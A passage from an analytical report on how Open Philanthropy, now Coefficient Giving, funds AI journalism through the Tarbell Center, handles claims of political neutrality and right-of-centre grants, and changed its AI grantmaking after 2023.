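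In an appeal for donations on Manifund, Tarbell also listed journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years as a problem with coverage. Reporters can reasonably doubt that forecast, which is disputed. Tarbell therefore has a point of view about AI, and its notices probably attract applicants who share it, much as Horizon's early notice did.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, spoke to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, who said that Tarbell fellows work under the outlets' own editors. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the organization "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted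 four Tarbell fellows. The connection is close, but there is no evidence that anyone used it to influence a story.

If Tarbell's money affects coverage, it most likely does so by determining who gets a start on the AI beat and how many reporters a newsroom can assign to it.

### The $10 million programme

*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), published by Semafor on 4 October 2026, reported that Tarbell would fund mainstream and independent coverage of AI until the end of 2027. Tarbell, not Coefficient Giving, runs this programme.

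Before this programme, Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in journalism grants over four years, in amounts from $1,000 to $20,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. New grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000, and a few projects could get millions. The first, for $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, the American public radio network. Another $250,000 went to NPR's "Power and Influence" team for work on AI, politics and money. Together, these two grants are nearly twice what Tarbell had committed in the previous four years.

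Roush's (2026) summary of Tarbell's announcement, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, names no donor for the fund, but Manifund's figures strongly suggest that most of the money must come from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell's other donors have given a total of $2.9 million since 2022, and Tarbell has presumably spent some of it. Even if all of it went into the fund, Coefficient Giving would have to cover the remaining $7.1 million unless Tarbell found new donors. Critics who say Coefficient Giving is paying for NPR's coverage are therefore probably right about most of the money, but this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving chose NPR.

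Tarbell's priorities for the fund include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, investigations of lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, China, and AI's effects on jobs. They also include AI's "transformative potential", which allows for positive stories. Abu-Fadel describes the political work as covering AI companies and the groups aligned with them. A good test of Tarbell's independence would be whether it pays a newsroom to investigate Coefficient Giving, which also tries to influence AI policy.

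The choice of *Machine Gods* also raises a smaller question about Newton's earlier ties to Tarbell. Newton co-hosts the show, which received the largest known grant. Creative Writing News lists him on the "independent panel" that judged applications for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, alongside Shakeel Hashim, editor of Tarbell's newsletter, Transformer. Roose told Semafor that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions.

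### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The best-documented complaint from an AI company concerns an October 2025 article by NBC's Tarbell fellow, which reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had given money to Tarbell. OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change.

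OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers of a story about a company bullying its critics should know that one of those critics helps to fund the organisation that pays the reporter. The gift was small, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates it to 2024, before the fellow started at NBC, but readers can't judge whether a connection matters if they aren't told about it. The added note named the institute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Readers would still have had to look up Tarbell's funders to learn that its largest donor was Open Philanthropy.

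The article suited the institute, a donor, because it made OpenAI look bad and the institute look like a victim. However, Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting, and the company declined to comment to him. Encode, which had different main funders, had made a similar accusation about OpenAI's subpoenas. The story was newsworthy whoever paid the reporter, and nobody has shown that the institute suggested it or saw it in advance.

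Tani thought the fellows had produced scoops, including some critical of Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media was already at a record low. Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading expert on nonprofit media ethics declined Tani's request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

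### The Washington Examiner's articles

The Washington Examiner published its first article on Tarbell in November 2025, around the time Semafor started asking questions. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It listed stories about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bias, data security, data centres' energy use, and models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals.

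Only the last of these is close to Open Philanthropy's main worry. Most of the others are present harms of the kind Raji had accused the funder's network of ignoring. The newspaper also gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who were covering many of the same topics. A stronger test would compare a fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, or an outlet's coverage before and after a fellow arrived.

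The newspaper acknowledged some positive stories but said the same reporters often wrote negative ones too. In October 2025, for example, the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese technology company had used AI to make its research more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study suggesting that flattery by AI models could harm people's mental health. A reporter on the AI beat would normally write both stories, and neither gives much support to the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival.

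Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, wrote on Manifund that its journalists had read the papers they asked about and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. He also said they often asked critical questions. As a donor he is sympathetic to Tarbell, but he had dealt with several of the fellows as a source.

The Examiner also described a grant that did not go through Tarbell. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth". The Argument later ran a piece arguing that people need to be able to sue AI companies, and a favourable review of a book that warns of human extinction. The review in particular suited the funder. But the grant was for other subjects, and it would have been unusual for a new policy magazine to ignore AI in 2025.

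By September 2026 the accusation had changed. Bass (2026) claimed on X that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares paid for an "AI Doom Machine" that included Tarbell. Three days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) took up the argument in the Examiner that Anthropic's allies backed supposedly independent organisations warning about AI. "Allies" is a loose word here, since Tarbell's main donor is the philanthropy of an Anthropic investor and some Tarbell fellows have criticised the company.

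### The New York Times and Transformer

In November 2026 the financial blog ZeroHedge accused The New York Times of hiding a conflict of interest involving an essay about what Anthropic's employees believe. The essay was by Jasmine Sun, whom the newspaper had just hired to write about AI, and it ran on 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese report on the accusation, describes two sources of money.

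One was the Omidyar Network, which had paid Sun $50,000 for a reporting residency earlier that year. The network had bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, which were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The other was Tarbell. Crosson replied that Tarbell had not funded the essay. It had funded an article by Sun about data centres in August, and that article disclosed the grant.

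If Crosson is right, Tarbell met its own standard. The omission that mattered was Sun's recent funding from Omidyar, a large shareholder in Anthropic, the company the essay was about. The essay asked whether Anthropic could keep to its safety mission after going public, and an investor would be unlikely to pay someone to raise that question that day. Omidyar said its residents have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that it or Tarbell influenced the essay. The Chinese report also repeats a Fox News figure of more than $4.7 million for Coefficient Giving's gifts to Tarbell. Fox probably missed one or more large recent grants, since Manifund's total is almost five times higher.

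Tarbell's defence is harder to apply to Transformer, because Tarbell publishes it directly, without an outside newsroom. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, Coefficient Giving is the main funder but the newsletter's staff keep their editorial independence. On the same page, Transformer sets out "core views" about AI and promises debate beyond them. On 9 November 2026 Transformer's editor called for Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November.

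The timing alone does not show that the newsletter influenced Huang, and nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving asked for the article. But critics are right that Coefficient Giving funds a publication that campaigns for a position on AI. Transformer is open about this on its ethics page, though many email subscribers will never visit that page.

### Other newsrooms' rules and other donors

Nonprofit newsrooms have long accepted money from donors who care about particular subjects. The Institute for Nonprofit News's standards let a newsroom take donations for coverage of a topic as long as the donor gets no right to review or influence the work. Tarbell's terms meet that condition. AJI, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, has adopted the institute's standards.

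Under its stricter *Gift Acceptance Policy*, the Center for Public Integrity seeks money for priorities it has already set itself and accepts no assignments or commissions from funders. For its new fund, by contrast, Tarbell publishes a list of subjects and newsrooms apply. This makes little difference to an outlet that already wanted a reporter on AI lobbying, but an outlet that creates the job because a grant is available has let a donor set part of its agenda, even if the donor never sees a draft.

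Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, discloses gifts of $5,000 or more. Investigate Midwest, a smaller outlet, says in *Donor transparency* that it does the same and refuses donors whose gifts its board considers a conflict of interest. One donor supplies 89 percent of Tarbell's money, so lowering its threshold would change little.

A bigger weakness is that Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't require it. Even when they do, a note that mentions only Tarbell leaves out Coefficient Giving, just as a Senate report on a Horizon fellow would probably list only Horizon. Tarbell could fix both problems by requiring newsrooms, as a condition of its grants, to disclose its support and name its largest donor.

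Other foundations also pay for AI journalism. In May 2026, Humanity AI, a joint fund of ten foundations, announced more than $18 million in grants covering journalism and other subjects, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Granted AI lists the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists around the world report on AI, among the recipients. Pooling the money makes it harder for one foundation's opinions to dominate, an advantage Tarbell lacks.

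OpenAI is also a large donor to newsrooms. In July 2026 it renewed its $5 million support for the American Journalism Project, which funds local news (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*). Two months later it promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, for AI fellowships run by the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The American Journalism Project has used OpenAI's money largely to help newsrooms build AI tools, so this money influences what reporters write about AI less directly than Tarbell's grants do. But those newsrooms may need to investigate OpenAI, and an editor who depends on its cash and software has a reason to cover it less critically.

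## Claims of political neutrality and grants to the right of centre

Conservative critics such as the Bull Moose Project treat Coefficient Giving's grants and Moskovitz's donations to Democrats as parts of one political operation. Coefficient Giving says the AI policy work it supports is nonpartisan. Some people in the AI safety field complain instead that Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party kept the funder from supporting conservative work on AI.

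### What the funder has promised

In November 2025 a spokesperson said that Open Philanthropy supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, as Roytburg reported. A year earlier Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that reducing catastrophic risks from AI was "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal" (*lukeprog's Quick takes*, lukeprog 2024). He added that almost all the work the funder supported in the United States was nonpartisan or bipartisan and dealt with policymakers from both parties, but he did not say what the exceptions were.

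Political neutrality is partly a legal duty, since Good Ventures and most of the grantees are charities that must stay out of election campaigns. An organisation can obey that rule and still lean heavily to one side. A charity can also fund a group that does political work, as long as the grant pays for something else. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that in 2020 the New Venture Fund, a charity, gave $86 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a political advocacy group, and $44 million to America Votes, which gets progressive voters to the polls.

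Muehlhauser said that grantees talk to both parties, but a think tank staffed by Democrats could do that too. He did not quite promise to fund organisations on both sides, which would go further than the law requires. He acknowledged that most people working on AI policy were left of centre and had mostly left-of-centre contacts, so he considered work that engages conservatives "especially urgent and neglected".

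Open Philanthropy has never claimed to be neutral about AI policy itself. In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and needed "substantial regulatory guardrails". He also said that his staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and that grantees often disagreed and sometimes argued for opposite ones. Republicans and Democrats who want few rules on AI are therefore equally right to see Open Philanthropy as an opponent. Pelosi, Lofgren and Newsom, all Democrats, opposed SB 1047.

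### The donors' gifts to Democrats

Moskovitz and Tuna favour the Democrats. In September 2016 they pledged $20 million to Hillary Clinton's campaign and other Democratic groups, which would have made Moskovitz the third biggest donor of that election, according to Fortune (2016). In an essay announcing the pledge, the couple admitted to "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections". They gave more than they had pledged. InfluenceWatch, a directory run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists $18,478,200 in political donations from Moskovitz that year and $7,880,900 from Tuna.

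In 2020 Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden, and perhaps about twice that, counting gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors. Fortune (2024) reported in September that he had given $3 million to Future Forward, the main super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. He gave Future Forward a total of $38 million that year, according to *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal that cites the Financial Times.

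| Election | Known donations | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $26.4 million | Hillary Clinton and Democratic groups |
| 2020 | More than $50 million | Joe Biden |
| 2024 | $38.9 million | Future Forward and Biden's campaign |

These sums add up to at least $115 million. The Bull Moose Project's figure of $135 million for Moskovitz's personal political giving looks plausible, since smaller gifts and other years could account for the difference. Nearly all the money in the table went towards the three presidential elections in which a Democrat ran against Donald Trump. Opposition to Trump is a simpler explanation for the donations than AI policy, which was hardly an issue in the first two elections.

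Moskovitz's politics and his interest in AI overlapped at least once, though. In February 2024 he met Biden at a San Francisco hotel, ostensibly to discuss AI safety, and soon afterwards he and his wife gave at least $929,000 to Biden's campaign. The meeting cannot have shaped Biden's executive order on AI, which he had signed almost four months earlier, and there is no evidence that Moskovitz asked for any particular policy. But very few people get to talk to a president about AI safety, and most funders of think tanks on the subject are not among the president's biggest donors. An opponent of AI regulation could reasonably object to that access even if every grant went to nonpartisan research.

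### Whether the donors and the funder are one

InfluenceWatch describes Coefficient Giving as part of Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaking network and its 501(c)(4) as a "political arm". Open Philanthropy's governance gives critics some support. Moskovitz and Tuna sat on the boards and covered the operating costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, so they were paying the people who advised them.

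Open Philanthropy responds that it works for many donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz had always intended its research to be "shared infrastructure" for other donors too. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks, and had directed tens of millions of dollars of their money in the previous year. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, but gave no figure. Habryka conceded that the share for AI governance might be much lower.

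The legal separation matters because Moskovitz's donations to Future Forward come from his own money, unlike grants to think tanks. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers don't have to approve his donations, and its grantees aren't taking money from the Democratic Party. But his political activity can still affect the grants. In a 2024 forum discussion, Moskovitz listed "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" among the nonfinancial drawbacks he had to weigh.

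In the same discussion, Moskovitz explained how he came to worry about grantees' politics. In 2019 the funder made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed the couple for him. A public statement helped only a little. Moskovitz concluded that people would hold him responsible for whatever followed from a grant, even if others had made the decisions in between. A donor who believes this will be wary of any group whose politics he dislikes, such as a conservative policy group.

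### Habryka's charge and Muehlhauser's reply

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was withdrawing from several areas, without naming them. That November Tremlett (2024), in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which groups had lost money. One reply reposted a comment by Habryka, who had written that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who he said was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right.

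Habryka worried mostly about the effect on other groups. Many AI policy organisations depended on this one funder. If their leaders suspected that working with conservatives could cost them their grants, they would avoid it without being told to, and AI safety would gradually become a Democratic cause. He said his view was partly speculation, pieced together from things he had heard. He also had a personal stake, since Lightcone had lost the funder's support.

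Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, answered Habryka's claim with "This is false" but offered no evidence. Another commenter pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported to discuss foreign aid with conservative lawmakers. Habryka replied, fairly, that he had been talking about American politics.

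He also narrowed his claim, accepting that the funder would pay for explicitly bipartisan work such as Horizon's. He thought many of the funder's staff would gladly fund more groups on the right. But he predicted that if a former Horizon fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, Horizon's funding would be in danger, while the same success by a Democrat would do no harm. No known case has tested this prediction. The little evidence available is against it, since Good Ventures gave Horizon a large grant in 2023 even though some of its fellows worked for Republicans.

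In clarifications posted on 14 November, a week after Robinson's denial, Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". A commenter asked whether readers should infer anything from the fact that he had not mentioned Good Ventures. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, but were very different from what Habryka had described.

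Habryka had therefore overstated a real restriction, and Robinson's flat denial had given readers the impression that none existed. The commenter who drew out the admission did not object to donors following their values, but he thought a funder this large should say clearly what it won't pay for, so that others could fill the gap and people could plan their careers around it. Muehlhauser only partly met that request. Another commenter asked which "kinds" of advocacy he meant, and he did not answer in his later replies in the discussion. He also did not name the other funders or say how much they had given to conservative groups.

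Muehlhauser said that the restriction made little practical difference because his team was short of good projects, not money. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work on catastrophic AI risks, but that his team had found only a few projects worth funding in years of searching. Habryka didn't believe this. He thought that Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had cut it off from people who could do the work, and said that its involvement had done slightly more harm than good in the one or two cases he knew of. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had found those projects weak.

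A shortage of good proposals would look much the same under either explanation. If conservatives believe that a funder backs Democrats, few will apply, and its staff will honestly report that there is little to fund. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know how many right-of-centre groups had applied, how often the staff recommended them, and how often Good Ventures or another donor rejected the recommendation. The funder has not published this information.

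On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced on the forum that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not regard this as a big change, because other donors had been available. The earlier restriction had nevertheless lasted through the first eight months of Trump's second term, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress and contacts on the right were especially valuable.

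### The grants on record

Habryka tried to settle the argument by using o1-preview, an OpenAI model, to search a list of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. The search found no grant to a right-of-centre political organisation in the United States. Jeff Kaufman, another forum member, suggested running the same search for the left, which found 11 left-of-centre grants out of 151, worth $6.4 million or about 4 percent of the total.

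Kaufman thought the model had defined the left poorly, because it counted animal welfare work and housing groups, whose pro-market ideas divide progressives. He found it reasonable to count the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy co-founded by a Democratic secretary of state. Their three grants, all for foreign aid, come to just under $2 million, or 1.2 percent of the total. None of the 11 grants concerned AI, so the exercise did not show that the funder favoured Democratic groups in the field Habryka was complaining about.

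The model also missed a grant that contradicts his original claim. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* records a July 2024 grant of $423,500 for AI safety policy to a centre-right think tank in the conservative State Policy Network. The 11 grants the model listed all date from January to June, so the July grant may not have been on the list yet. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $552,500 to the same think tank for the same work, bringing the total to $976,000.

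But the July payment was an "exit grant", made a month after Good Ventures announced its withdrawals. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. Politics is one possible reason, but Open Philanthropy had also given an exit grant to the Center for AI Safety, which is not a conservative group. In 2020, several years before the argument about AI began, it gave an exit grant for immigration work to a group it called "a libertarian think tank", according to Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center*.

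Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy organisation whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. The group works with both parties. Open Philanthropy also recommended $636,000 for AI governance work at the institute founded by Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister of Britain.

| Recipient | Political connection | Amount | Purpose |
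|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Centre-right | $976,000 | AI safety policy |
| Niskanen Center | Libertarian, according to the funder | $200,000 | Immigration policy |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | President is a former Democratic congressman | $3 million | General support |
| Tony Blair Institute | Founder led Britain's Labour Party | $636,000 | AI governance |
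| Clinton Health Access Initiative | Linked to the Clinton family's foundation | $993,775 | Foreign aid |
| Albright Stonebridge Group | Co-founder served a Democratic president | $1 million | Foreign aid |

The table shows that the funder has paid for a little right-of-centre work on AI. If it has spent at least $200 million on AI policy, as seems likely, the $976,000 is less than 0.5% of the total. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has no obvious party connection, received nearly twelve times as much in a single grant. The share for conservative groups is probably higher, because grants that other donors made on Muehlhauser's advice do not appear in Good Ventures' records. Most of the AI policy money has gone to organisations that belong to neither party, such as RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If there is a Democratic tilt, it comes mostly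 from the people who work in the field, as Muehlhauser suggested.

### Which conferences the funder sponsored

In November 2025 a similar argument broke out over political conferences. Open Philanthropy had set up an "abundance and growth" programme to support housing reform and better ways of funding science, with about $20 million a year from Good Ventures. A forum commenter thought the programme exposed effective altruism to political risk. As evidence, the commenter said the funder had sponsored a conference that invited a champion of "deportation abundance" and had sponsored an even more controversial event that year.

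Another commenter asked which event this was, searched for it and found nothing. The first commenter then admitted having confused WelcomeFest, a gathering of centrist Democrats, with Abundance 2025 because the two shared speakers and ideas. Open Philanthropy was listed as a sponsor only of Abundance 2025, held in Washington that September.

The complaint about the speaker was stronger, because Charles Lehman, who works at a conservative think tank, had appeared on a panel at Abundance 2025 rather than just borrowing the word for a post online. But he had called the book that popularised the abundance movement "fundamentally misguided" and said he did not belong to the movement. The funder's defender argued that any policy conference open to both parties will include speakers whom some of its sponsors find offensive. The Foundation for American Innovation was among the conference's 15 co-hosts,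 so a funder that wanted no connection with people like Lehman would have had trouble working with the American right at all.

A similar mix-up had occurred the year before over Manifest, a forecasting conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants the United States to become a kind of monarchy, had hosted an afterparty for it. One commenter believed that most of Manifest's money had come from Open Philanthropy. In the discussion that Tremlett started, one of Manifest's organisers wrote that the conference had never received money from Open Philanthropy, and guessed that its choice of speakers had made it too risky for the funder's reputation.

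The people who made these mistakes follow the funder closely and mostly wish it well, which makes it easier to understand why Moskovitz feared being blamed for other people's events. In 2024 he wrote that he no longer wanted to find out that he had "paid for the platform" of someone he loathed. The funder sponsored Abundance 2025 a year later, which suggests that it would still accept some of that risk for a cause it wanted to support.

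### Conservative outreach and the appearance of buying it

If caution about reputation left conservative outreach unfunded, it may have been a serious mistake by the funder's own standards. Muehlhauser thought such work was urgent, and Republicans had won the presidency and Congress nine days before his post. A new group needs time to hire staff and earn legislators' trust, so one that could not raise money in 2024 was unlikely to have much influence in 2025. Other donors could pay for the work, and Public First Action started its own project for conservatives, but not until July 2026.

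Grants to conservatives also let critics say that the funder bought them. Lucas came close to saying this in May 2026, when he wrote about three organisations that had given Anthropic feedback on how its Claude models handle elections. One was the Foundation for American Innovation, and he counted its $976,000 from Coefficient Giving among the "left-leaning cash" behind the three. His own figures weaken the suggestion, because two conservative foundations, Bradley and Scaife, each gave the think tank more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Their combined total of at least $1.2 million exceeds Coefficient Giving's two grants.

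The think tank's president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no single funder supplied more than 10 percent of its revenue and that its work shaped funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". Any grantee would make the second claim, but the 10 percent limit does protect the think tank's independence, because an organisation can afford to lose a tenth of its income. A new conservative group that relied on Coefficient Giving for most of its budget would find the accusation much harder to answer.

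Critics on the left object to this kind of funding too. The Hewlett Foundation, a large donor to environmental and other causes, supports American Compass, a conservative economic policy group. The Daily Beast and The New Republic linked the grants to Project 2025, the plan that more than 80 conservative organisations drew up for the next Republican administration, and implied that Hewlett had hidden them. Hewlett replied that it had disclosed the support on its website, at events and in the press. Disclosure did not prevent the articles, but Hewlett could cite it in response. Coefficient Giving can cite a similar record for its grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, but not for right-of-centre projects that it passed to donors it has not named.

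Apart from concerns about reputation, a funder might turn down conservative groups because it disagrees with their views on AI. One forum commenter suspected that right-of-centre think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation were, on balance, speeding up the AI race. A funder that believed this could reasonably refuse to support them, since its grants would buy access to Republicans but also promote policies it considered dangerous. However, a rejected applicant could not tell whether the funder objected to its politics or to its views on AI.

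Muehlhauser had encouraged right-of-centre founders to answer the funder's open call for AI governance proposals. According to a copy of the call kept by Longterm Wiki, the funder has since shifted staff time from the call to finding important gaps itself. That could help conservatives if the staff seek them out, but it also makes the staff's existing contacts more important, and Muehlhauser had said that contacts in this field were mostly on the left.

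## What changed in the funder's grants and disclosure after 2023

By October 2025, when Good Ventures became more open to right-of-centre work on AI, reporters and politicians had been criticising Open Philanthropy's role in AI policy for two years. During that time, the funder's disclosure changed more than its grants. Its AI giving grew quickly, and it kept funding several of the grantees who had drawn the criticism.

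### AI grants before and after October 2023

Grants for AI were already growing before the first controversy. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and found an increase of about $9 million a year, though the line explained only 40 percent of the variation between years. Extending the line to 2025 gives $105 million. The funder committed $351 million that year, but its total includes security and fieldbuilding, which Grilo may not have counted in full.

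The figures for 2024 and 2025 also show which kind of work grew fastest.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 241% |
| Security, fieldbuilding and other work | $122 million | $194 million | 59% |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |

Technical research rose from 27 percent of the total to 45 percent. The rest of the portfolio also grew by more than half, so the change is hard to describe as a retreat from other work. The funder might have shifted toward technical research to stay out of politics, since senators rarely object to laboratory experiments. But technical research is also expensive, because it needs a lot of computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to budget for both.

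These totals do not separate out policy grants and may omit some of them, so individual recipients are a better guide. RAND is the best test, because its part in Biden's executive order drew the most specific complaint about the funder's influence. Excluding biosecurity, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in April and October 2023, and another $16 million between January 2024 and May 2025. The terms also stayed loose. Open Philanthropy again let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend one of the later gifts, and he put the $6 million into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

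Other grants also continued or grew. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received its $11.5 million in 2025. Journalism funding, which critics find especially objectionable, grew from a grant of under $1 million for the Tarbell fellowship in September 2023 to a total of $23.1 million. Some older policy grants, notably the $97 million for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were larger than anything RAND or the institute has received since. Open Philanthropy made those grants between 2019 and 2021, so the scrutiny cannot explain why later ones were smaller.

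Open Philanthropy ended its support for the Center for AI Safety with an exit grant in October 2023, the month of Politico's first article. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a typical grant investigation takes one to three months. If the process was similar in 2023, Open Philanthropy was probably already working on the decision before the article came out.

The number of grants is harder to compare. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 published AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each, but did not separate policy from other work. Grilo found almost no trend in the size of grants up to 2022. By 2026 they were clearly getting bigger, and most of the funder's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks dated from that year.

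### The expansion in 2026

In its September post, Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for planning to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. The first was that many experts thought transformative AI, or AI that would remake society, might arrive within a few years, and that AI's progress at coding and the leading companies' revenue made this look more likely. The second was that Coefficient Giving expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to have time to hire and plan for it. Both reasons could plausibly explain the plan even if critics had no influence on it.

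The $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new research organisation, was nearly as much as the funder had committed to all of this AI work in 2024. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* put the base grant at $108 million and said the other $52 million depended on the organisation's hiring and need for computing power. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, alongside experiments. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, and the two went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

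The $160 million does not fund lobbying, so counting it as money for political influence repeats Sacks's mistake. Relying on one donor is still a risk to Resolution's independence, and Resolution hopes to raise money from other donors once it has results.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations, is closer to what the critics complain about. It is backed by talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The funder wants institutions comparable to aviation's certification authorities and finance's independent auditors, so some of the new groups may well want a say in regulation. Horizon had been easy to attack because it started as a project inside Open Philanthropy. Three years later, the funder considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist.

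The funder has also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, whereas someone worried about hostile coverage would be more likely to add reviewers. The funder approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He wants to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

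The funder has also remained active in Washington. It hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there and advertised other policy jobs in the city during the summer of 2026. In a newsletter from around the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving also advertised for a communications officer on AI safety and a grantmaker to strengthen communications across the AI governance field. It advertised those two jobs soon after Sacks's accusation and may have been responding to it. But the funder was also doubling its AI grants and had just changed its name, so it had reason to fill them anyway.

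### The 2024 withdrawals and the search for donors

Good Ventures' decision to leave several areas in June 2024 is much stronger evidence of outside pressure than the timing of a grant, because Moskovitz described his own reasons, which included worries about retribution and about being blamed for what grantees did. His main example was the anger over Chesa Boudin, though, so these worries do not point to coverage of AI policy in particular. A donor could also reach the same decision out of personal values, without any press coverage.

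The exit grants from this period add little evidence about why the funder's grants changed. Open Philanthropy gave $582,000 to FABRIC, a grantee in its programme for building up the field of catastrophic risk, as an exit grant to cover about a year of operations, but did not say why it was ending support. A funder may make such a grant because the recipient embarrasses it, its own priorities have changed, or it thinks the work is weak.

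Open Philanthropy gave a financial reason for seeking other donors. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fitted its founders' plan to spend down their fortune. To keep growing, Open Philanthropy would have to find money elsewhere. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of that year's total.

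The situation had changed by March 2026, when Berger's letter for Coefficient Giving described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving". Coefficient Giving still kept looking for other donors. One obvious reason is the money that Anthropic's and OpenAI's success might create. Another is that Good Ventures had stopped paying for some kinds of work, including some conservative advocacy, and the grantmakers needed others to fund it. Moskovitz's caution about politics therefore probably made outside donors more valuable. Press criticism of the funder's dependence on one couple may have done so too, but the reasons Berger published were about budgets and opportunities.

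### The new name and the effective altruism label

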